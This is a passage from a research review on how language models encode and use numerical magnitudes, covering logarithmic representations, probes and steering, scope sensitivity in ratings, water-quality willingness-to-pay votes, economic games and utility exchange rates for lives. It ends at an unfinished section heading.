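Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for such an order in two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The test covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to a year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in short sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity".

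For the representational similarity analysis, Cacioli averaged each number's activations over the sentences and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. Cacioli then compared these distances with the ones that different codes would produce. An evenly spaced code, like the marks on a ruler, would put 100 and 200 ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, while a logarithmic code would put both pairs the same distance apart, because the numbers in each pair differ by a factor of two.

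Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at all 16 layers in the upper half of both models, for numbers, durations and distances. With logarithmic spacing, the rank correlation between predicted and measured distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, it was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. A third model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, also had logarithmic spacing.

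Calling this encoding "logarithmic" is slightly too precise. As Cacioli acknowledges, any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar correlations, and for durations in Llama, a power curve fitted better than a logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers. The encoding also depends on how the text expresses the amount. The activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for two different durations in the same unit.

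Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the text that models learn from, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. In a sample of web pages containing six million whole numbers, the frequency of a number n fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.77. A system with limited capacity does best to keep common values well apart and crowd the rare ones together. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Testing it would require training a model on text with different number frequencies.

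### Horizons from tomorrow to five hundred years

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters encode the time until an event. They used 500 sentences about something people are waiting for, each in ten versions that differ only in when it will happen. In one, a family is waiting for a child to be born "tomorrow", "next week", and so on through to "in five hundred years".

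Their main tool was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, and the weights then define a direction among the activations. Gupta and Shenk trained a probe at every layer to separate short from long horizons in a different set of sentences, such as "this afternoon" from "in five years". It was right about 99 per cent of the time at the best layer. They then measured how far along the probe's direction the average activations for each of the ten horizons lay. The positions closely followed

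$$\text{position} = a + b \ln(\text{days})$$

which accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of the variation between horizons, depending on the model and averaged over its layers.

Gupta and Shenk's data are too weak to support their conclusion that the models encode the length of the horizon and not only its rank. The logarithms of the ten horizons rise in nearly equal steps, so they correlate at 0.995 with the ranks 1 to 10, and encoding by logarithm or by rank would produce almost the same positions. The logarithm fit better than the ranks at 97 per cent of layers, but the average advantage was only 2.6 to 4.8 points on a standard measure of fit, and Gupta and Shenk treat any difference below 6 as inconclusive. Widely spaced amounts make compression and ranking hard to tell apart inside a model, just as they do in its answers. More closely spaced horizons, such as ten, eleven and twelve days,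 would be a better test.

Two curves more flexible than a logarithm fit clearly better in every model. Both can flatten at long time horizons, and Gupta and Shenk report mild flattening at several centuries. The models may therefore have trouble distinguishing one century from five, but some of the sentences at that range are so absurd (a birth in five hundred years) that the activations may reflect more than time.

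The researchers also steered the model, which means they changed its activations as it ran. They shifted the activations for a short horizon towards those for a long one, let the remaining layers run, and used a probe at the last layer to estimate the probability that the horizon was long. For sentences that named a date, this probability was typically 2 per cent with no shift, 50 per cent with a third of the full shift, and nearly 100 per cent with the full shift. Shifting in a straight line worked about as well as following the curve through the ten averages, so a single direction is enough to change the horizon that the later layers represent.

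The model wrote nothing in this experiment, so it doesn't show that steering the probe also steers the answer. A related experiment by Gupta and Shenk did measure the model's output. They took a long-horizon sentence's position along a single time direction and copied it into the run for a short-horizon sentence. This changed the next-token probabilities in six of the models, but hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the logarithm fits that model as well as any other. They cannot say whether Llama uses another direction or the run was faulty.

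### Why a straight-line probe can read a curved code

Before Cacioli, researchers disagreed about how models space numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, while Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to read numbers out and concluded that the spacing was even. Both results can be right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. For example, a straight line from the logarithm of 100 to the logarithm of 120 misses the logarithm of 110 by only about 2 per cent of the difference between the two endpoints.

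That explanation is not enough over a range like 1 to 1,000, but a probe can also choose among thousands of activations. The distance between two numbers, by contrast, depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most. Those directions can be logarithmic while a minor one still rises evenly with the number, and a probe can use that one and ignore the others. If researchers train the probe to predict the logarithm of the number, a logarithmic code already has a straight-line relationship to the target.

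A probe can also fit the numbers it was trained on when the model does not encode their size. Cacioli's probe fitted its 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, but this is weak evidence because it had 4,096 activations to weight. Success on numbers a probe was not trained on is stronger evidence. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports this test on seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, a probe for the logarithm recovered new numbers with a median error of 2.3 per cent in artificial prompts and 19 per cent in scientific papers. The 2.3 per cent figure depends on a narrow prompt format, and a probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on numbers in scientific notation.

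### A logarithmic code is not insensitivity

It is tempting to connect this compression with the flat answers people gave about oil ponds. But a logarithmic code keeps everything needed for a proportional answer. A larger amount always has a larger code, so the order survives, and the formula can be inverted to recover the amount q from the code c:

$$c = a + b \ln q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = e^{(c-a)/b}$$

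With a = 0 and b = 1, the codes for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds are 7.6, 9.9 and 12.2. Raising e to each code gives back the original number, even though the codes are close together. Slide rules use the same logarithmic spacing, and engineers multiplied with them for centuries.

If a model has such a code and its answer hardly changes with the amount, either noise has blurred the code or the model has not used it to produce the answer. Noise is unlikely to be the reason when the amounts differ greatly. An error of 2.3 per cent is about 0.023 on the logarithmic scale, whereas the codes for 2,000 and 200,000 are 4.6 apart, which is 200 times that error. Even with the 19 per cent error in scientific papers, the gap is more than 25 times the typical error. Noise matters more for close amounts. Yuchi and colleagues found that when two numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, their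 estimates of the numbers were too noisy to show which was larger.

Even a very simple step from code to answer would produce ratings that respond weakly to amount. Suppose a model's rating rises linearly with its code, so that it rates the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds at 30, 40 and 50. The scope elasticity is 0.12 between the first two ratings and 0.10 between the last two. The answers look heavily compressed even though the model's code distinguishes all three amounts. None of these studies measured both the code and a rating for the same amounts, so it is not known whether models do this.

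### Encoded but not used

Models can also fail to use an amount that a probe can easily decode. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, with only one in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe on the last token of the question identified the larger number in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models themselves answered correctly in only 50 to 70 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chose the second number almost every time.

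The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on the task while the models saw only one worked example. But when Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task as well, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent. It seems the models had the information but could not reliably use it to answer. The problem is smaller in more capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which got 94 per cent without extra training. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

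Cacioli found similar gaps. Llama chose the larger of two ordinary numbers 99.9 per cent of the time. Mistral also encoded numbers logarithmically, but it kept choosing by position and scored 50 per cent. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although they encoded each in order. Converting units may have caused that failure, since the questions mixed them ("1 year" against "200 days") and Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit version. A version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions encoded numbers just as clearly but still scored 50 per cent, so the encoding seems to come from learning to predict text, and the ability to use it from later training.

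The parts of a model where an amount is easiest to read may not be the parts that matter for its answers. When Cacioli shifted Llama's activations at layer 5 along the direction for number size, the model's comparisons changed four times as much as when the shift was in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, they changed only 1.2 times as much. Gupta and Shenk ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, once by how well a probe could read the time horizon from them and once by how much altering them changed the output. Almost no heads were in the top ten of both rankings.

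### Rating twenty pence and twelve pounds

Marks and Vollberg, whose experiments provided the earlier example of compressed ratings for small wins and losses, tested nine models trained as assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and one base model, which had only learned to predict text. A prompt described a game with a 50 per cent chance of winning or losing a certain sum, and the model rated the outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They presented each of the 20 sums as both a win and a loss, and ran each assistant model 30 times.

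All nine assistant models rated each outcome in a separate prompt. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also rated the outcomes with the previous questions and the model's answers included in each prompt, and again with all 40 outcomes in a single numbered list.

The curve that Marks and Vollberg fitted has the form of a law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed for sensations such as brightness:

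$$\text{rating} = k \times \text{sum}^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is the scope elasticity, and k is the rating for £1. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) applies the same law to a model's judgements of visual quantities. It distinguishes the exponent, which describes how estimates stretch or shrink over a range, from the model's ability to tell two close values apart. A model with an exponent of 0.1 could still put every sum of money in the right order.

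The exponents in separate prompts are at most 0.37, far below the roughly 0.88 that researchers have estimated from people's choices about money. Marks and Vollberg then repeated the task with the two focal models and a different story, in which the model learns that a stock it owns has risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 per cent. In both versions, the exponents changed with how the models were asked.

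| Model and task | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | One list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, wins and losses in pounds | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.34 and 0.45 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, wins and losses in pounds | 0.20 and 0.17 | 0.56 and 0.53 | 0.96 and 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, rises and falls of a stock | 0.26 and 0.30 | 0.52 and 0.57 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5, rises and falls of a stock | 0.30 and 0.43 | 0.66 and 0.68 | 0.99 and 0.98 |

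When a sum is ten times as large, an exponent of 0.16 multiplies the rating by about 1.4 (10^0.16), while an exponent of 0.97 multiplies it by about 9.3 (10^0.97). On GPT-5 nano's fitted curve for separate prompts, winning 20p rates about 21 and winning £12 about 40, so sixty times the money less than doubles the rating.

The top of the scale limits how high these exponents can go. GPT-5 nano rated a £1 win at about 27 in a separate prompt. A proportional rating for £12 would then be over 300, but the scale stops at 50, so the highest possible exponent between £1 and £12 is 0.25. The model would have had to rate £1 at about 4 to leave room for proportional answers. A separate prompt didn't state that £12 was the largest sum, but the model still gave £1 more than half the maximum rating. It seems to be responding to the fact of winning, with a small adjustment for the amount.

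Some models rated wins and losses with very different intensity. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of up to £2 an average rating of 38 and losses of £6 or more an average of about −26, so it rated a small win as more intense than a much larger loss. Eight of the nine models had a higher k for wins than for losses, whereas people in a similar task rated the two about equally. A scale symmetrical around zero would not by itself produce this difference.

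The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also had a very low exponent, about 0.07, and rated wins as more intense than losses. If this result holds up, the compression does not come only from training a model to be an agreeable assistant, and may reflect how people write about winning and losing. Marks and Vollberg treat it as preliminary because it comes from one model and an earlier version of the prompts.

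### Does comparison reveal a sensitivity or create one?

Marks and Vollberg interpret the change in exponents as a change of strategy. On their account, a model relies on associations from its training when it sees one sum, but can set each rating relative to the others when it sees several. The sceptical explanation, as before, is that the list only prompts the model to spread its answers over the scale.

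On the sceptical account, Kimi could be spacing its ratings evenly by rank or converting pounds to points in proportion. The sums happen to distinguish these two versions, because half of the 20 were £2 or less. Even spacing by rank would have put winning £2 at about 25, halfway up the positive side of the scale. Kimi's fitted curve puts £2 at about 9 and £12 at 50, close to the proportional values of 8 and 50. Kimi therefore used the sizes of the sums, not only their order. But it also matched the largest sum to the top of the scale, as a model would if it were simply converting pounds to points.

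In 25 of its 30 runs with the list, GPT-5 nano simply gave the sum as the rating, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 got +12 and losing £12 got −12. It left most of the scale unused, so spreading answers over the range cannot explain its exponent of 0.98. Marks and Vollberg count these ratings as legitimate because they are symmetrical and have the right signs. They are legitimate in that sense, but copying the number from the question produces perfect proportionality without any valuation of money.

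Lists also change the form of the answer, since the model writes 40 bare numbers in a row. Prompts that show earlier ratings test comparison better, because the model still rates one sum at a time. With these prompts, the exponents for sums of money rose to between 0.34 and 0.56, so ten times the money multiplied the rating by 2.2 to 3.6. Comparison seems to matter even without the list format, though less than the list results suggest.

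When earlier ratings were in view, individual runs varied widely, from nearly straight lines to curves that were almost flat after the first few pence. This may be because the model's first ratings act as a modulus, a reference value for the later ones. A model that starts by rating 50p at 35 has little room left for £10, while one that starts by rating £10 at 40 can place 50p far below it. Marks and Vollberg randomised the order, so their data could be used to test whether the first sum predicts the shape of the curve, but they do not report this test.

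They also did not test an unbounded scale, or one with ends tied to particular outcomes. If exponents from separate prompts stayed near 0.2 on an unbounded scale, the limit at 50 could not be causing the low values. If the exponents rose to near 1 when the prompt stated that 50 stood for winning £12, the low values would have come from the lack of a unit, not from a failure to represent the amount.

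Models' estimates depend more on the amount when the amounts appear together in a list, so an inability to read the amounts is unlikely to explain the low exponents in separate prompts. But the stronger effect in lists may only reflect an easy pattern for the model to continue, as people who judge items side by side may only want to be consistent.

### Ratings and choices

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. If the ratings measured what money is worth to a model, they should predict these choices. On GPT-5 nano's fitted curve, winning £10 rates about 39 and winning 20p about 21. Half of 39 is less than 21, so a model that maximised its average rating would take a guaranteed 20p over an even chance of £10. But GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 99.9 per cent of the trials where it paid more on average than the guaranteed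 sum, and in 0.2 per cent of those where it paid less.

Four other models also chose largely by average value. GPT-4o mini, which had the flattest ratings, was much less consistent. It took the gamble on 83 per cent of trials when that was the better bet and on 54 per cent when it was the worse one. The 29-point difference shows that it still responded to the sums, which was unclear from its ratings.

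In a more formal comparison, the ratings generally predicted choices less well than the sums of money did. Marks and Vollberg built one statistical model of the choices from each run's own ratings and others from the sums of money. When the language models had not seen their earlier ratings, the money-based versions predicted both focal models' choices far better. When they had seen them, the money-based versions still did better for GPT-5 nano. The ratings did better for Kimi, but this advantage disappeared when the money-based version was fitted to each run separately.

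This result means that a flat set of ratings is no guide to whether a model will take account of amounts when it has to act on them. It doesn't show that these models have one value for feelings and another for decisions. The difference between ratings and choices may be another effect of comparison, since a choice always puts two outcomes side by side. A person can also think that winning £10 would feel only a bit better than winning 20p and still sensibly choose the £10.

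### Ratings without a number to compare

Sums of money are easy to compare because the question already contains a number. People also use models to rate things that don't come with a number, such as the harmfulness of a comment or the quality of an answer. Judging these items together changes the ratings but doesn't noticeably improve them.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into different batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers, much more than rewording the instructions did. Yet the models distinguished between the classes that human judges had assigned about as well in batches as when they judged items one at a time. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, shuffling changed only 3 to 4 per cent of decisions. Larger models were steadier,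 with changes of 6 to 15 per cent.

The direction of the change also depends on the model. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models rated an answer to a factual question after seeing other answers that were either all correct or all wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and two open models rated the same answer lower after correct answers than after wrong ones, a contrast effect, while Mistral-7B rated it higher. These opposite shifts suggest that comparison does not simply reveal a stable judgement.

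The rating scale also affects the scores models give. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested 16 versions of a scale that differed in format, range or use of negative numbers, and had three open models score texts on each with varying amounts of written reasoning. More reasoning reduced the effect of the scale only slightly. But for Qwen3.8 27B, changing the range moved 19 per cent of the texts into another category at the lowest level of reasoning and 22 per cent at the highest.

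## Prices, recommendations and totals when the amount changes

Once a model has rated an outcome 50 on a scale that ends there, it can't rate a larger outcome higher, but a price has no upper limit. Prices also matter in practice, because people ask models whether a purchase or a ballot measure is worth its cost. In the most careful test of how such advice responds to scope, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Daniel Alexander and Catherine Kling gave six models a survey about water quality that economists had already used with American households.

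### A vote on cleaner rivers

Vossler and colleagues had run the survey in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey grades water from Level 1 (natural state) to Level 6 (extreme degradation) and asks people to vote on policies that would improve it but charge each household a yearly tax for five years. Alexander and Kling kept the survey's text but told each model that it was advising a four-person household with a stated income. The model could reason freely but had to end with yes or no.

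The adviser role was chosen because it makes failures easier to interpret. Someone who would pay less for more clean water may have limited attention or unusual tastes, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

The nine scenarios combine each of three improvements with each of three regions. The first improvement raises every area by one level. The second raises every area worse than Level 3 to Level 3. The third raises every area worse than Level 2 to Level 2, so it achieves everything the second does and more. The regions are the watershed around the home, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, and the full study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger than either watershed.

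Each model voted on every scenario at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year, for household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Each combination received ten votes, for a total of 2,700 per model and 16,200 in all.

A single vote contains no price, so Alexander and Kling looked for the tax at which a model stops recommending the policy. Suppose it votes yes ten times out of ten at $500, seven times at $1,000 and three times at $1,500. The first tax with fewer than half the votes in favour is $1,500, and they count that as the model's willingness to pay. They also fitted a smooth curve to the votes, in which t is the tax:

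$$P(\text{yes} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta t)}} \qquad\qquad \text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here α reflects support when the policy is free, and β reflects how quickly support falls as the tax rises. The model is equally likely to vote yes or no when βt = α, or at a tax of t = α/β. If support hardly falls as the tax rises, β is close to zero and α/β is not meaningful.

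### Models that vote yes at any price

At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 votes on the two watersheds, including those on a tax of $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000. Neither model's votes are enough to estimate a value for most of the scenarios, so they can't show whether that value depends on scope.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the policy concerned the distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any tax when it concerned the household's own watershed. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave clear demand curves. At a tax of $3,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and Terra did so 8 per cent of the time.

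Alexander and Kling then checked whether values moved in the direction that economic theory predicts. The Level 2 policy should be worth at least as much as the Level 3 policy it contains, and the only exception, from Haiku at the lowest income, could easily be chance. A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own, and it was in all 33 comparisons they could score. In 69 comparisons, values never fell as income rose.

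The full region should be worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower price on the region in five out of eight. In the clearest case, for a household with an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's fitted value was $1,620 for bringing the home watershed up to Level 3 and $919 for doing so across the whole region. GPT-4o's failures are small enough to be due to chance. One explanation for the reversal is that a model judges the region by a typical part of it, which is far from the home, much as people may judge 200,000 birds by one bird. The votes are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

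These tests are easy to pass because they check only the direction of a change and count a tie as a pass. A model that gave every policy the same price would pass both the Level 2 policy test and the full-region test. Ties are also likely when the price can only be one of ten tax levels. The two tests rule out scope elasticities below zero, while the attitude account predicts elasticities at or slightly above zero.

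### Twenty-five times the area

The fitted values, in dollars per year, are for a household with an income of $75,000 and are shown with the average values that Vossler and colleagues estimated for people.

| Who and which improvement | Home watershed | Distant watershed | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, one level | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, up to Level 3 | 1,220 | 485 | 1,058 |
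| Claude Sonnet 5, up to Level 2 | 1,808 | 651 | 1,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one level | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, up to Level 3 | 1,184 | 541 | 1,747 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, up to Level 2 | over 3,000 | 801 | over 3,000 |
| People, one level | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| People, up to Level 3 | 217 | 95 | 207 |
| People, up to Level 2 | 492 | 225 | 463 |

Sonnet 5's scope elasticity from the home watershed to a region 25 times larger is between −0.04 and 0.07, depending on the improvement. Terra's is 0.07 or 0.12 where its values are within the range of taxes. People's is just below zero, although this comparison is rough because their home watersheds varied in size. The decreases in value for Sonnet 5 and for people are too small to rule out chance. The model that passed every scored test of direction responded to area about as weakly as the shoppers in the oil-pond survey responded to the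 number of birds.

It would be unreasonable to expect a proportional response. Most families fish, swim and walk near home, and most of the region is far away. People and both models valued the distant watershed less than the home one, so the other 24 parts of the region should add less than 24 times the value of the first. A household earning $75,000 also can't pay 25 times $1,155 a year.

But the same figures make it hard to explain the flat response entirely by distance. Sonnet 5's values for a one-level improvement were $1,155 in the home watershed and $462 in the distant one. These add up to $1,617, more than its value of $1,463 for improving the whole region, which includes both. People's values for the two watersheds add up to $481, compared with $300 for the region. For these figures to be consistent, a family would have to place almost no value on cleaning distant rivers once its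 own was clean. That is possible, and we could settle it by asking for the value of improving the distant watershed when the home one is already clean. Without that question, the pattern looks much like what psychologists expect when answers express an attitude, with the whole valued at little more than its best part.

Household income had a far stronger effect than area. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1 per cent higher income raised the two newest models' values by 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, while surveys of people usually find an increase of well under 1 per cent. On average, Sonnet 5's values were also about four times as high as people's, and Terra's about six times. Alexander and Kling point out that a learned rule, such as taking a share of income and reducing it for distance, could produce much of this pattern.

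The study covers one survey and one kind of good, and ten votes per tax level leave a lot of noise. At $75,000, Alexander and Kling ran the two watersheds a week before the full region. They could request Sonnet 5 and Terra only by undated names, so the companies may have changed the models in between. The comparisons at $35,000, which they ran together, led to the same conclusions.

### The same good in another format

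In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked four of the models directly for the highest tax a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers for the nine scenarios ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet when they only had to vote, both models almost always recommended a $3,000 tax to a poorer household.

The yes votes may express approval of clean water, with the tax carrying too little weight to change the answer, or they may come from a simpler habit of saying yes. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested whether swapping the order changes the votes. Either way, a model can have a usable range of prices in one format and none in another. The direct answers were not stable either. When the models could reason before naming a figure, Haiku's answers became 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's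 2.3 times.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) extends this check to flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. It concludes that no single set of dollar values for the items can explain a model's answers to every type of question about them, as it would if the model had one value for each item.

### Recommendations about delays, pain and hotel rooms

Informal tests of scope on chatbots go back at least to 2023. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say what percentage of revenue a company should spend on a problem that cost each affected employee a day of work a week. The share of the workforce affected varied between chats. The recommended spending rose with that share up to 25 per cent, then stayed the same. It was also almost the same whether affected employees lost one day a week or could not work at all. When the questions came one after another in a single chat,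 the answers rose with the share affected, as ratings later did in the experiments by Marks and Vollberg. The model is long obsolete and the test was quick, but the test varied both the number of people affected and the harm to each, which few later studies do.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the next generation more thoroughly. Each model decided for a user whether to accept money in exchange for a longer wait, a walk, a delayed meal or a painful electric shock. They varied the inconvenience and the sum offered, from €0.10 to €1,000, and defined a model's price as the sum it accepted half the time. Most models had a clear boundary between acceptance and refusal.

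Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash both accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, which Cedro and colleagues call greedy. But the two models differ in how much their prices depended on the length of the wait. Llama's price for one hour was already €0.96, so four more hours added almost nothing. Gemini's price for one hour was €0.20, and five times that is €1, so its price, though very low, may still have risen in proportion to the wait.

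For pain, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 applied a threshold, accepting about €1 for any shock below roughly two thirds of the maximum intensity. This suggests that they sorted shocks into bearable and unbearable and took little account of differences among the bearable ones. Every model also had at least one scenario in which it turned down or undervalued money for no inconvenience, and some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious. Written reasoning reduced or removed this problem in most models.

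Changing the language of the question could affect the answer much more than changing the amount. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 in English and over €1,000 in Chinese.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, held the wait at 60 minutes and changed only the user's country. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted an average of $1.10 for the wait when the user was in Africa and $6.30 when the user was in Europe. A country's average income explained 84 per cent of the variation in that model's prices, but only 24 per cent for Mistral Large 3. As in the water-quality votes, some recent models adjust a price closely to income. The study doesn't show whether their prices would double for a two-hour wait, because it never changed the length of the wait.

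In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models chose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user, and the researchers estimated from these choices how much each feature was worth. An extra floor was worth 8 to 11 Hong Kong dollars to the three models that gave usable results, and 22 to people in an earlier study. The statistical model assumes that every floor adds the same amount, so these figures cannot show whether sixteen floors are worth twice as much as eight.

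Describing the same good in more detail more than doubled its estimated value. Llama 3.3 70B valued access to the hotel's club at HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and at HK$864 when it left these details out. Reusens and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions get more weight. Some increase is sensible because the details add information about what the club offers, but a test of scope should keep descriptions equally long and vivid for small and large amounts.

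### Ten thousand times the stake

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) varied the amount far more than any of these studies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player has no say. Ten models proposed how to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. The instructions and the figures for people came from a 2011 experiment in India by Andersen and colleagues.

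The results are average shares of the total, in the ultimatum game:

| Sum to divide, in rupees | People | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Kimi K1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.2% | 38.5% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 17.4% | 40.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 14.4% | 40.0% | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| 20,000 | 12.1% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | not tested | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

If the share offered is constant, the amount offered grows in exact proportion to the stake, which is an elasticity of 1. Sonnet 4.5 offered about 8 rupees out of 20 and 70,000 out of 200,000, an elasticity of 0.99. The elasticity is 0.90 for people and roughly 0.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro between stakes of 20 and 20,000 rupees.

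In this game, however, an elasticity near 1 is poor evidence that a model has considered the stake. Rejecting an offer of 10 per cent costs the second player 2 rupees when the stake is 20, but 2,000 when it is 20,000. That is about 160 hours' wages where Andersen and colleagues ran their experiment, so a proposer who considers the stake can safely offer a smaller share when it is high. People did offer smaller shares at higher stakes, but Sonnet 4.5 could have reached its answers by applying a customary percentage to any sum. Its shares changed a little, though not in a consistent direction. In the dictator game it gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but a fifth of 2,000.

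Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offered share fell at every step. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that it can consider the value of the stakes. But it offered about 1 rupee out of 20 and about 20 out of 20,000, which suggests a simpler explanation. According to the instructions, a proposer should offer the minimum possible if the other player only wants money. A model that followed this advice but rounded up its very small offers would produce the same falling share. Kimi K1.5 offered 1 rupee out of 20 every time and averaged 1 out of 200, then jumped to 380 out of 2,000.

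Here, too, the prompt's wording could affect offers more than the amount did. The prompt opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and repeating that instruction near the end raised the share of the stake that Kimi offered by about 30 percentage points.

### Numbers of lives

Human lives are the closest match to the birds in the oil-pond survey, but researchers usually ask models for choices rather than prices. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. They used seven ratios of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1, and kept the characters otherwise neutral. The models received each dilemma as text, as a picture that included the written description, or as a caption they had first written from the picture.

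With text, most models acted more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose. Llama 3.2 90B acted in about 10 per cent of cases when ten people would die to save one, and in about 60 per cent when one would die to save ten. With pictures, it acted in 30 to 35 per cent of cases whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, rarely acted with text and almost always acted with pictures.

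The models could read the numbers in the pictures, since they copied out the text with over 95 per cent similarity. They also responded to the numbers nearly as well with captions as with plain text. Their failure with pictures therefore resembles cases where a probe can find an amount that the model doesn't use in its answer. Yang and colleagues compare this failure to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the analogy is loose. Their finding that Qwen3-VL-32B was steadier than the 8B version is more useful because it suggests the weakness shrinks in larger models.

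Even the rising curves are only limited evidence that the models are sensitive to the number of lives. Every prompt showed both numbers, so the models could compare them directly. The study also varied the ratio but not the overall scale, so a model that treats 100 against 10 the same as 10 against 1 would also produce rising curves.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did vary the scale. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated a utility for each outcome that best explained the choices. For N units of a good, the utilities often fitted a logarithmic curve very well:

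$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. This doesn't establish that models care less about each additional life, because the distance between two utilities depends on how consistently a model chooses one outcome over the other. A model that tells amounts apart by their ratio, as it probably would if it represented numbers logarithmically, will have logarithmic utilities even if it values every life equally. Gambles would be a better test. A model that valued lives logarithmically would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, although the gamble saves 505 on average.

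The curve also affects the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

When utility rises slowly with the number of lives saved, a slight preference for one group is equivalent to a large difference in lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that for Qwen3.5 9B, saving 2 humans has a utility of 2.27 and saving 60 has 2.91, which implies a slope of about 0.19 against the natural log of the number saved. A utility difference of 0.43 between two groups would then equal a tenfold difference in lives. That difference is less than a tenth of the gap between saving 60 humans and saving one cockroach, which has a utility of −2.16. Striking exchange rates may therefore reflect a weak response to numbers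 as much as a strong preference between nationalities.

These utilities at least follow the order of the amounts. When the same model compared people of different religions, its three highest utilities were all for saving 1,000 people and its three lowest were all for saving one. But saving 2 humans ranked above saving 60 orcas, so the type of life can matter more than the number saved.

### Factual totals

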